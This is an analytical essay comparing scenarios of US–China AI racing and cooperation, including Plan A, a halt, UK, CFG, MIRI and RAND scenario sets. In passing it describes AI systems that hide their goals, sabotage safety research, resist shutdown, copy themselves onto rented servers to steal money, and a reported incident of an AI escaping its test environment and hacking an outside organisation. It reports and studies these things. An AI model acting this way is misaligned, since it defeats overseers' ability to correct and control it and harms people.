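Leading AI companies have the clearest reason to resist. Better algorithms are their main advantage over competitors, and Plan A would give those algorithms away. Companies that are behind would gain, because they could catch up. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says openness would cut AI companies' profits dramatically compared with an unrestricted race. It also predicts that much of the US executive branch would object to showing American research to China.

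Some people at the leading companies want the ability to slow down. More than 1,300 employees signed the July 2026 petition, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Clark reports in his AI newsletter that the signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic, as well as chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the signatories didn't offer to publish their algorithms, so the petition is weak evidence that they would accept Plan A.

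### Plan A or a full halt

The authors also outline what would happen without a deal. America could sabotage its rivals, use up its lead on safety work as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, or race. Their main cooperative alternative is Plan S, a halt to all progress in frontier AI for at least a few years. Governments could restart development once they had met some condition, such as enough progress on alignment or reliable lie detectors.

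Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty along these lines in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until somebody could develop superintelligence safely. The researchers acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

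A halt is easier to verify than Plan A because countries could declare their chips and allow physical inspections without giving the other side digital access to their data centres. A halt also requires fewer joint decisions, because the two governments don't have to agree on which new systems are safe enough to train.

The choice depends largely on how long a deal would last. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The authors think even a well-run Plan S could collapse within about a decade, and that the race would then resume with little safety research done during the delay. Plan A is meant to use the time before a collapse.

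| Question | Plan A is better if | Plan S is better if |
|---|---|---|
| How long will the deal last? | A decade or two | Many decades |
| Would more capable AI help with alignment? | Yes, and people can contain it | No, or it is too dangerous to use |
| Are secret projects a serious threat? | Yes, because legal AI has to stay ahead of them | No, because spies and inspectors would find them |
| Will the world become wiser during a halt? | Not by much | Yes, so a later attempt would go better |

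Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S because he disagrees with Plan A on the second question. He expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But he thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely.

The authors' main objection to a halt is weaker if governments also dismantle the industry that makes the chips. A reader suggested destroying the most advanced factories, the machines inside them and many existing chips. The reader estimated that if the deal collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate again. The authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry was that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter more in a world where nobody else had advanced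 AI. Since the authors are unsure, their case for Plan A over the most thorough version of Plan S is fairly weak.

### Could anyone get such a deal?

Mowshowitz lists "America would never do it" and "China would never do it" among the most common objections. He answers that in a crisis governments do things that seemed impossible shortly before. In January 2020 few people expected months of lockdowns or trillions of dollars in payments to households. The pandemic showed that governments can change course quickly, but each country could impose a lockdown without a rival's consent, whereas Plan A needs two governments that distrust each other to change course together.

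There may also be no terms that both America and China would accept. Mowshowitz quotes one commentator who thinks China would accept equality with America in AI but never a deal that kept America ahead, and another who thinks America would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz concedes that the bargain would be hard to find, but expects the large gains from a deal to help.

The plan also says little about how the two governments would settle disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on an AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The President and Xi threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to America. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither country would give its rival the power to wreck its economy without clearer rules. Kokotajlo replied that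 the team had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but that even this loose arrangement would be better than none. His reply gives a reason to want the deal, but it doesn't address why a government might be afraid to sign it.

Controlling chips also can't fully control algorithms. Suppose a dangerous AI takes a million chips to train, and better algorithms cut this number by two-thirds every year. Ten years later, anyone with 17 chips could train it, and finding 98.5% of the world's chips wouldn't prevent this. If the number fell by only a fifth each year, it would still take about 107,000 chips after ten years, and a secret project would be much easier to find.

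Plan A therefore needs regulators to slow research as well as count chips. One reader doubted that they could, and thought such agencies might at best halve the speed of progress. He imagined a small American agency, already overwhelmed with complaints, trying to stop an Indian company's seemingly minor improvement after competitors had copied it. Another reader wanted governments to ban researchers from sharing advanced methods at all. The team answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, though it was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible.

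The problem of slowing algorithmic progress remains unsolved. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* asks how much limits on large experiments would slow it, and says that governments may need to limit total compute instead. The MIRI treaty would ban dangerous research directly, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people working on an idea than a data centre.

Finally, the plan needs an unusually wise American government. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped the team improve the scenario, complained that readers can't tell which events are forecasts and which are hopes. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, called the scenario's politics deeply naive. The team responded that planning is useful even though no plan survives unchanged, and it published a list of its assumptions. That is a fair defence of writing the scenario, but it doesn't make a wise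 government more likely, and the team says it knows much less about politics than about AI.

A less wise government might still carry out part of the plan. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, thinks verification and openness would achieve a good deal even if governments handled the rest badly. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The two countries could begin that work before either decides to slow down.

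## How do other scenario sets treat rivalry and cooperation?

Unlike *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, some scenario sets treat rivalry between countries as one factor among several. These sets can include futures that a simple division between race and cooperation leaves out, such as a world where nobody cooperates but AI is still fairly safe. The axes the writers choose determine which futures appear.

### The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030

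The UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. The office worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and with the science and technology department. The scenarios update a 2023 set that drew on more than 70 experts. Civil servants use them to test policies, so the scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do in response.

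Each of the five scenarios has a score from 1 to 5 on six axes: capability, distribution, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. Distribution is how many companies and countries can build or use the best AI. Security covers whether AI does what its operators intend and stays under their control, and how much harm criminals and hostile states do with it.

| Scenario | Cooperation | Security | AI by 2030 |
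|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 | Progress slows, and AI changes less than people expected |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 2 | Progress slows, but open-weight models nearly match closed ones |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 5 | AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and mostly helps workers |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 | AI is about as capable as in Augmented Growth but replaces many workers |
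| Take-Off | 1 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and hides its goals |

In four of the scenarios, the two scores are within a point of each other. Transformation Economy is an exception, because researchers make AI systems fairly safe although countries barely cooperate. The Government Office for Science argues in its background evidence that no country can guarantee security alone, since AI development is global. That problem partly remains in Transformation Economy, where open-weight models still help attackers and the new safety techniques are still hard to enforce worldwide.

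Transformation Economy's cooperation score of 1 is also misleading. A 1 is supposed to mean that rivalry over the most powerful and militarised AI drives countries apart and into conflict. That fits Take-Off, which has the same score. In Take-Off, an arms race is as tense as the Cold War, the leading American companies have joined a partnership with their government, and China has nationalised its AI sector. But Transformation Economy has no arms race between governments. Two American companies hold nearly all the market, and countries such as Britain depend on them and have little bargaining power.

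Across the five scenarios, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.69, and it rises to 0.96 without Transformation Economy. Both record what the writers decided to put in each story, so even a strong correlation reflects how the writers matched the scores and isn't evidence about how cooperation affects safety.

Take-Off replaces a 2023 scenario called AI on a Knife Edge, which scored 4 for safety and 2 for cooperation. In 2026 the writers merged that scenario with another and lowered both scores to 1. They said they wanted to bring out misalignment and the AI race more clearly, and cited no new finding about races. A future that had been fairly safe despite weak cooperation became the set's main example of a race making AI dangerous.

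Even where both scores are high, cooperation may not be what makes AI safe. In Augmented Growth, dangerous accidents first lead developers to work harder on safety and bring governments together, and the standards those governments then agree on also help. The background evidence allows for this too, since poor security can push countries to cooperate, although low cooperation can also weaken security.

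Even at the top cooperation score of 5, strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue, but countries share some rules and the supply of chips is fairly stable. In Augmented Growth, allies including the European Union and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) set common safety standards, but compliance is only partial and suspicion grows that some countries are cheating. The scale covers only outcomes that the writers considered plausible by 2030, so an agreement as strict as Plan A in *AI 2040* would probably lie beyond its upper end.

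A high cooperation score also does not mean that AI advances slowly. AI advances rapidly in Augmented Growth, which has a higher cooperation score than the two scenarios in which AI slows. In Open Frontier, rivalry between states slows AI because conflict in East Asia and export controls limit the supply of chips.

Cooperation scores no higher than security in any of the five scenarios, so the set has no example of countries that work together well but fail to make AI safe.

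### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, do include such a case. They wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, though their positions on these two axes are approximate.

Rivalry is on neither axis. It was one of the team's nine yes-or-no factors, separate from international agreement and alignment. The Centre for Future Generations counted the United States and China as in an escalating rivalry if both governments had launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI, for example by spending more than $10 billion or nationalising companies. To count, an international agreement had to bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union.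 A world can have neither an escalating rivalry nor an international agreement, as in the first two scenarios below.

| Scenario | The United States and China | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Fear of an arms race fades because AI seems unlikely to decide wars | A Bright Winter: investment collapses, but cheap AI remains useful | Decentralised Mayhem: criminals exploit open models |
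| Big AI | China invests heavily without starting an arms race | The Agent Economy: AI does much of the work, and the gains go to a few | Silicon Blackmail: three American companies can block laws they dislike |
| Diplomacy | The two countries agree on limits after an accident | Licensed Utopia: a treaty licenses a few closely inspected companies | Unstable Pause: the limits start to give way |
| Arms Race | Both run secret state projects and attack each other's | Hot War: they fight over Taiwan | Multipolar World: they reach an uneasy truce |
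| Take-off | Each government backs its leading developers, and safety comes second | The Cognitive Revolution: AI brings abundance | Loss of Control: AI systems seize power |

In Big AI, companies compete fiercely, but there is no arms race between states. In Silicon Blackmail, the surviving companies also cooperate with each other against governments. When the European Union tries to limit how they use data, they jointly warn that they might leave the European market. After months of negotiation, the EU weakens its rules. American states then face a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer stricter regulation, but none wants to lose its AI services.

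Diplomacy shows how countries can cooperate on AI without ensuring that it is safe. In the Nova Breach of late 2027, an AI copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams and cryptocurrency theft. Governments hold a summit and pay for more safety research. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models to the public, but not from developing them internally, because neither country will risk falling behind and the technology to verify a full halt isn't ready.

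Both endings follow from that deal, and they diverge because of a technical breakthrough, not because leaders in one trust each other more. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI models and soon find a reliable way to prevent AI from scheming against people. A treaty between dozens of countries follows in 2031. In Unstable Pause, alignment research lags, partly because the ban on public release leaves many outside researchers without access to the models they need to study. In 2031 the American president approves a limited pilot of the newest system in secure government data centres. China does the same within days, and each side privately treats its pilot as a sprint.

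Take-off, on the race side, has a matching pair of endings. In both, governments have put speed ahead of safety testing. In one, most AI systems still promote human welfare, though people have lost much of their say. In the other, the systems have only been pretending to promote it. Özcan and colleagues therefore hold the politics constant within Diplomacy and within Take-off and vary whether alignment works. No pair compares a race with an agreement while keeping AI equally well aligned. The set is useful for thinking about what a technical failure would mean in each political setting, but it can't isolate how much danger the race adds.

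In both endings of Arms Race, the danger is war rather than AI turning against people. The Centre for Future Generations at first assumed that an arms race between states would lead to acute conflict, but it added the Multipolar World ending because the experts it consulted thought a long standoff was also possible. In that ending, an extreme race leads to cooperation between powers that don't trust each other. China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action, and the US and China agree to pause some military AI projects. The EU and several neutral countries send auditors to data centres and chip factories. The EU then asks to develop advanced AI of its own, arguing that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand, and the two superpowers agree on condition that they can monitor Europe in turn.

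### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's four responses

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four scenarios. Each is a different way for governments to respond to advanced AI, rather than a combination of positions on crossed axes. Researchers at the institute later drafted the treaty to halt AI development.

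- **Light-Touch:** Private companies race one another, and governments interfere little.
- **US National Project:** The American government takes charge and races to build superintelligence, so that it can control AI development everywhere.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** The great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to wreck each other's projects.
- **Off Switch and Halt:** Countries build the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them.

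Threat of Sabotage is hard to call either a race or cooperation, because AI development slows down, but out of fear of attack. For this to last, each country must be able to see what its rival is building and stop it before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in. Barnett and Scher suspect that keeping everything visible might take so much coordination that the arrangement would come to resemble an Off Switch.

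Off Switch and Halt separates building the means to stop AI development from deciding to stop it, which people often treat as one step. A government that doubts the danger could help build those means without agreeing to stop now. The monitoring involved could also help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous models.

One scenario can lead to another. As AI becomes important to national security, Light-Touch could turn into a US National Project. Rivals might sabotage that project in response, and the resulting standoff could lead to a negotiated halt. A story with one branch point and two endings hides the possibility that a country could race for several years and then cooperate.

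Barnett and Scher rate each scenario low, mid or high on four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and a lasting bad outcome such as a global dictatorship. Moving from Light-Touch to a US National Project lowers the danger of misuse from high to low, because a single project can guard its models better than several companies. But it raises the danger of war from mid to high, and loss of control stays high. Ending the race between companies does little for alignment if a race between states replaces it. Threat of Sabotage is rated mid for loss of control and high for war.

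Only Off Switch and Halt gets a low rating for loss of control, but the ratings rest on the strong premise that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. Barnett and Scher hold this view and openly favour a halt. If they're right, the danger depends mainly on whether a scenario delays superintelligence. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would rate loss of control much lower in a US National Project, but there would still be a danger of war, or of a government using its superintelligence to seize power.

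### RAND's eight outcomes

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They drafted the scenarios from existing research, then revised them after interviewing 26 people, mainly AI experts. They looked for the futures that would change the world most, even unlikely ones, and assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world.

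One of their axes is whether AGI development is centralised. The other is who gains power as a result.

| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| America's adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
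| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Rivalry is part of how this set measures results. Two of the four rows depend on whether the United States or its adversaries come out ahead, and cooperation counts as a success for America when it unites democracies. No axis measures safety, and safe AI that belonged to a hostile government would count as a bad result. That makes sense for a study of American power, but readers can learn little about alignment from it.

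Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralisation a crucial determinant of what happens between countries. The grid alone can't support that claim, because the writers filled every cell on purpose and each kind of result appears once in each column. The argument has to come from the stories and the interviews. Centralisation may still affect how power shifts. With a single developer, one country could gain a great advantage, while with many developers, groups other than governments could become powerful enough to destabilise the world.

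### The four sets compared

These sets share contributors as well as ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. So was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of talk of an AI race, who also contributed to the UK government's set. None of the four sets comes from China, so each relies on Western writers to imagine what Beijing would do. If several sets describe an arms race in similar terms, their agreement supports the idea less than agreement between teams working separately would.

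| Set | Futures | Main axes | Can safety vary apart from cooperation? | Are companies and states separate actors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | 5 | Capability, distribution, security, adoption, job losses, cooperation | Yes, each has its own score | Yes, though they partly merge in Take-Off |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5, with 10 endings | Speed of progress, concentration of development | Yes, alignment and agreement are separate factors | Yes, though they partly merge in Arms Race |
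| Barnett and Scher | 4 | None; each scenario is a response by governments | Partly, but alignment is hard in all four | Yes, companies race in Light-Touch and the government in US National Project |
| Pavel and colleagues | 8 | Centralisation of development, who gains power | Safety has no axis of its own | Partly, but the results are mostly about states |

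## Where do scenarios put the choice between racing and slowing?

Writers who use race or cooperation as a branch point have to decide when the choice comes, how capable AI is by then, who chooses and what triggers the choice.

| Scenario | Date | AI at that point | Who chooses | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | October 2027 | Better than any human at AI research | Ten company leaders and officials | A leaked memo about a misaligned model |
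| *AI 2040* | 2029 | Still needs people to do AI research | The American and Chinese governments | Alarming incidents and an election about AI |
| Diplomacy (Centre for Future Generations) | 2027 to 2029 | Can copy itself onto rented servers | The American and Chinese governments | An AI that escapes and steals money |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | None | Varies between stories | Nobody | None |

The UK set has no branch point. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026) describes five stories that range from slowing progress to take-off. Much of the difference between them is in how far the technology advances. The Government Office for Science left out British policy, so the stories don't show ministers making any choices.

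Capability is a better basis than dates for comparing the other scenarios, because it affects what a government can still do. The AI Futures Project gave its two scenarios different years because it is unsure when AI will take over AI research, as Daniel Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast. Richard Ngo wanted the team to remove the dates from *AI 2040* so readers would focus on the details. Mowshowitz replied in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that critics would then have complained about the missing dates.

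### Better options or better evidence

A government that chooses early can still count chips, tighten security at AI companies, pass laws and negotiate with its rival, but it has to act before there is much evidence of danger. Waiting may bring better evidence, but AI advances further during each month of delay. In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's work on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, so a month of delay allows as much progress as unaided humans would make in about six weeks. By August 2027 the work is 25 times as fast, and a month allows about two years' worth.

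There may not be enough time left for diplomacy. Without a deal, AI in *AI 2040* would go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in two months, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. In 2026 the United States and China took four months to begin talks on AI after agreeing to hold them.

Whether it is wise to wait depends on how well a late slowdown would work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, a disaster would do 100 units of harm, and slowing down does 5. A government that slows down early accepts the 5 units of harm and, to keep things simple, always avoids the disaster. A government that waits slows down only if the danger turns out to be real, and its late slowdown works with probability *w*. Its expected harm is 0.2 × (5 + 100(1 − *w*)), or 21 − 20*w*, so waiting is better only if *w* is above 80%. If the chance of danger were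 6%, waiting would be better whenever *w* was above about 22%, so people who doubt the danger have good reason to wait.

There are reasons to expect *w* to be low. Waiting may not produce clear evidence, since a misaligned AI could hide its goals until it no longer needed to, as Kokotajlo argued in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Even in October 2027, OpenBrain's safety team has only circumstantial evidence against Agent-4. The AI might also resist being shut down. By then Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and the AI Futures Project now thinks it might not "go down without a fight."

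A government can justify early action more easily if the measures would be useful even if the danger proved small. IFP recommends such policies, including research to make models safer and society more resilient. They focus on severe, irreversible harms and barely slow the spread of existing AI. If such measures cost 1 instead of 5 and removed the danger, waiting would be no cheaper even if a late slowdown always worked. Measures that cheap probably wouldn't remove the whole danger, but they would still allow a larger slowdown later.

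### What the October vote hides

The committee's 6–4 votes in *AI 2027* mean that two people changing their minds decide whether humanity survives. They have that much influence because many other people have already made choices, or lost the chance to make them. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe several of these earlier choices:

- **Early 2026:** OpenBrain's security is typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 staff, and defences against foreign governments are a distant prospect. A year later China steals Agent-2.
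- **May 2027:** OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment. But it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government knows nothing about the models that OpenBrain uses internally.
- **July 2027:** OpenBrain's American competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow it down. They are too late, because the President already supports OpenBrain.
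- **August 2027:** American diplomats study how an arms control treaty for AI might work, but officials prefer to extend America's lead.

Another decision in May requires OpenBrain's staff to have security clearances. Some people who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence, because officials fear they might leak information. If the process had also removed the whistleblower who leaks the memo in October, there might have been no vote.

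The late vote makes the story dramatic, and it may be realistic, because few people will know enough to intervene if AI research accelerates sharply in secret. But better security in 2026 or a stricter definition of deployment would not have depended on who sat on the committee, and Congress could have required both. A reader who looks only at the vote could miss these options and conclude that the best way to prevent a disaster is to get the right ten people onto a committee.

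*AI 2040* gives governments an earlier choice but has a similar gap. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. Many Americans want regulation whatever China does, and he thinks China would be more likely to accept rules that America already followed.

The options in *AI 2040* may also be too narrow. Its American presidential candidates debate five plans in 2028, from racing to a complete halt. A reader commenting on its announcement asked why no candidate proposes that the government take over the AI companies. The reader argued that the government already has some of the legal powers it would need, and that the simplest proposal might win an election in which voters disliked those companies. A takeover would change who could make a deal with China,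 since officials would no longer have to persuade the companies to keep it.

### How long a lead lasts

A developer that slows down alone uses up its lead. Suppose it is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of the follower's speed. Every month the follower makes one month of progress and the leader makes *f* of a month, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *f* months. The lead therefore lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months.

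| Lead | Leader's speed compared with the follower's | How long the lead lasts | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Half | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | Standstill | 2 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | Half | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | Standstill | 6 months | 6 months |

The last column shows how much later the leader reaches any given level than it would have at the follower's speed. The total delay equals the lead, however the leader uses it up. Slowing down gently only spreads the delay over a longer period.

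The slowdown in *AI 2027* roughly fits the formula. OpenBrain is two months ahead in October, replaces Agent-4 with a less capable model, and has lost its lead by December. But the formula compares the leader with the follower, and the leader is often faster. In August, DeepCent is progressing half as fast as OpenBrain. If that is still true in October, OpenBrain could halve its speed and stay two months ahead indefinitely. Slowing down this way wouldn't solve its problem, though, because Agent-4 would still be doing the work.

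Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that American companies were about six months ahead of China. He also told Rodriguez and Cox that aligning a superintelligence would probably take more than a year. If both estimates are right, and the two sides otherwise move at the same speed, America can't get enough time by slowing down on its own. It would have to slow China too, by agreement or by force. In *AI 2040*, Plan B is the option of force, and it ranges from strict export controls to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

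Theft can end a lead early. Suppose a developer with a six-month lead slows to half the follower's speed and expects the lead to last a year. After four months, it is four months ahead. If the follower then steals a model that puts it only one month behind, the lead will last another two months instead of eight. A stolen model can also speed up the follower's own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that stealing Agent-1, an earlier model, would make China's research nearly 50% faster. If the follower in this example sped up that much, the lead would last only about one more month. A leader that plans to slow down therefore has a strong reason to improve its security first.

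Copying keeps leads short, but it could also help the leader, because a follower that depends on copying has less to copy when the leader slows down. For this reason, Kokotajlo expects China to slow down if America does. Let *s* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. If the follower's copying slows by the same proportion as the leader, the lead lasts *L*/((1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)) months. When half of the follower's progress comes from copying, a leader that is two months ahead and slows to half speed keeps its lead for eight months instead of four.

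That is probably too optimistic. A follower six months behind can keep copying what the leader did in those six months, even if the leader stops, and runs out of things to copy only once it has nearly caught up. Dependence on copying may therefore do more to keep China from overtaking America than from catching up.

### Talks and public opinion in 2026

American and Chinese officials began talking earlier than in either of the AI Futures Project's stories. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The talks took place in September alongside trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid and constructive. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*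 (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two sides agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). His summit with Xi Jinping in Washington that week ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the two governments agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

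This is more than the diplomats in *AI 2027* achieve before superintelligence, but the summit set no limits on the AI that either country builds. The planned channel would be most useful if the choice came late, because two governments with only two months to act would have little time to arrange whom to call.

Public opinion is another possible trigger. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that AI is already deeply unpopular in the United States. But people can dislike AI without voting on it, and McGuire notes that AI isn't on Gallup's list of the issues that matter most to American voters.

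The same difference affects events in *AI 2027*. In July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. The White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance, but keeps trying to win the race. Policy changes only in October, after the leak, when 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. If Gallup's list is a fair guide, American opinion in 2026 was closer to what the story describes in July than in October.

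McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicts that both parties will have anti-AI candidates by then. That would match the trigger in *AI 2040*, but it might come too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the next president takes office in January 2029. If he is right, the new president would face a choice more like the one in *AI 2027*, with AI research already automated and little time left.

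### One branch or many

Governments may never face a single choice between racing and slowing down, even though a story needs a turning point. How many chances they get depends on how fast AI improves. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the fastest pace, a year of events would take about ten weeks and one meeting could settle the outcome, while at the slowest, the same events would take five years and several elections, accidents and rounds of talks could each change the direction. The Centre for Future Generations spreads the decisions in its Diplomacy scenario over about four years, from an accident in 2027 to a pilot of a new system in 2031.

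The American government was already making smaller choices in 2026, such as Trump's June order on voluntary checks before release. A company can keep developing its next model during the review, so the order reduces its lead only slightly, and a later president could cancel the order. Small measures can also make bigger ones easier. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, quotes a critic who objected that the order lays the groundwork for requiring companies to get licences for their models. Supporters of licensing could see that as an advantage.

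Congress has also created a committee on the future of AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) summarises the law, which puts the committee under the defence secretary and has it study where AI is heading, what risks it brings and what America's adversaries are doing. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It also develops policies for adopting AI, but it does not vote on whether a company may keep using a model, as the committee in *AI 2027* does.

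Even Kokotajlo, who co-wrote both stories, pictures Plan A as ongoing cooperation rather than a single agreement. He compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted and spied on each other were in constant contact about what to do next. He also supports smaller domestic steps, such as protecting whistleblowers or requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. A government could adjust that ratio every year as it learned more.

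Events can also change the odds of racing or slowing without deciding the outcome. In July 2026 an AI system from OpenAI broke out of its test environment and hacked an outside organisation. Afterwards, according to Lawfare, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the chance that America would simply race from 30% to 20%, and raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18%. These are one person's judgements, but they suggest that a series of frightening incidents could have the same effect as a single crisis.

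Some choices still can't be reversed. A company can't recover a stolen model, and it may not be able to regain control after letting an AI with hidden goals design its successor. The people who take such steps may not see them as turning points. If a company makes ten decisions that each have a 5% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, even though each decision looked fairly safe at the time.

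## Can AI be made safe without cooperation between states?

In the UK government's Transformation Economy scenario, researchers make AI fairly safe although countries barely cooperate. People have proposed six ways this could happen. The leading developer could use its lead to work on safety, or a government could restrain its own companies by law. Alignment could take so little extra effort that even developers in a race adopt it. States could threaten to sabotage each other's projects, one coalition could get far enough ahead to set the terms for the others, or engineers could build defences before dangerous AI arrives.

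Each proposal has to account for a foreign rival that takes no precautions. Some might make that rival careful or harmless. Others only hold the rival off for a time, and governments then have to negotiate anyway, when AI is much more powerful.

### Spending a lead on safety

In the formal models, a developer with a large enough lead can choose full safety without any agreement. Real leads are short, so a lot depends on how much safety work can be done in a few months. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, later a co-author of *AI 2040*, sorted strategies against misaligned AI into Plans A to D, according to how much political will there is and how many months it allows for safety work. The *AI 2040* team uses a revised list, which *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises.

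| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The American and Chinese governments | Slow down together |
| B | The American government | Sabotages foreign projects to gain time |
| C | The leading company | Spends its lead on safety |
| D | At most a safety team with little influence | The company races, and the team does what it can |

Plan C can work without help from any government. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of working notes by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, the plan assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead. The company develops its AI until it can automate both AI research and safety research. It then stops making the AI more capable and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. Finally, it leaves the AI to build successors and deal with competitors.

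The company stops late because better AI gets more safety work done each month. If it has six months for safety research and AI makes that research three times as fast, it gets 18 months' worth of work. If it waits until AI makes the research ten times as fast, it gets five years' worth. But by then it depends on a system that might be sabotaging the research, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

The company still has competitors after the handover. Greenblatt and Larsen describe four things its AI could do about them: give them its alignment method, outpace them, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Giving away the method works only if it demands little enough that a racing developer would use it. Regulation could stop an American competitor, but stopping a Chinese one would require Beijing's consent. Outpacing or sabotaging everyone else is a bid for dominance. Plan C therefore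 mostly postpones cooperation.

Greenblatt and Larsen call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C. They also expect real companies to act less sensibly than Plan C describes, racing past the point where they should stop and gradually losing control of the work without ever deciding to hand it over. By comparison, Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out Plan A. But the *AI 2040* team thinks something like Plan A has only a 5–20% chance of happening.

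Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks people should therefore keep Plan C ready as a backup. In *Against SURA* (2026), he criticises what he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that careful companies should stop at once and warn the world, whatever their rivals do. In his version of Plan C, several careful companies could pause together until the first careless one caught up. He argues that if those companies quit the race now, they give up that chance and may get nothing in return.

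In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that every racer can reason this way. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalistic calls for America to win, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. A Chinese company could adopt Plan C word for word and cast the Americans as the careless ones. If both sides did so, each would shorten the other's lead, and neither would have the months the plan depends on.

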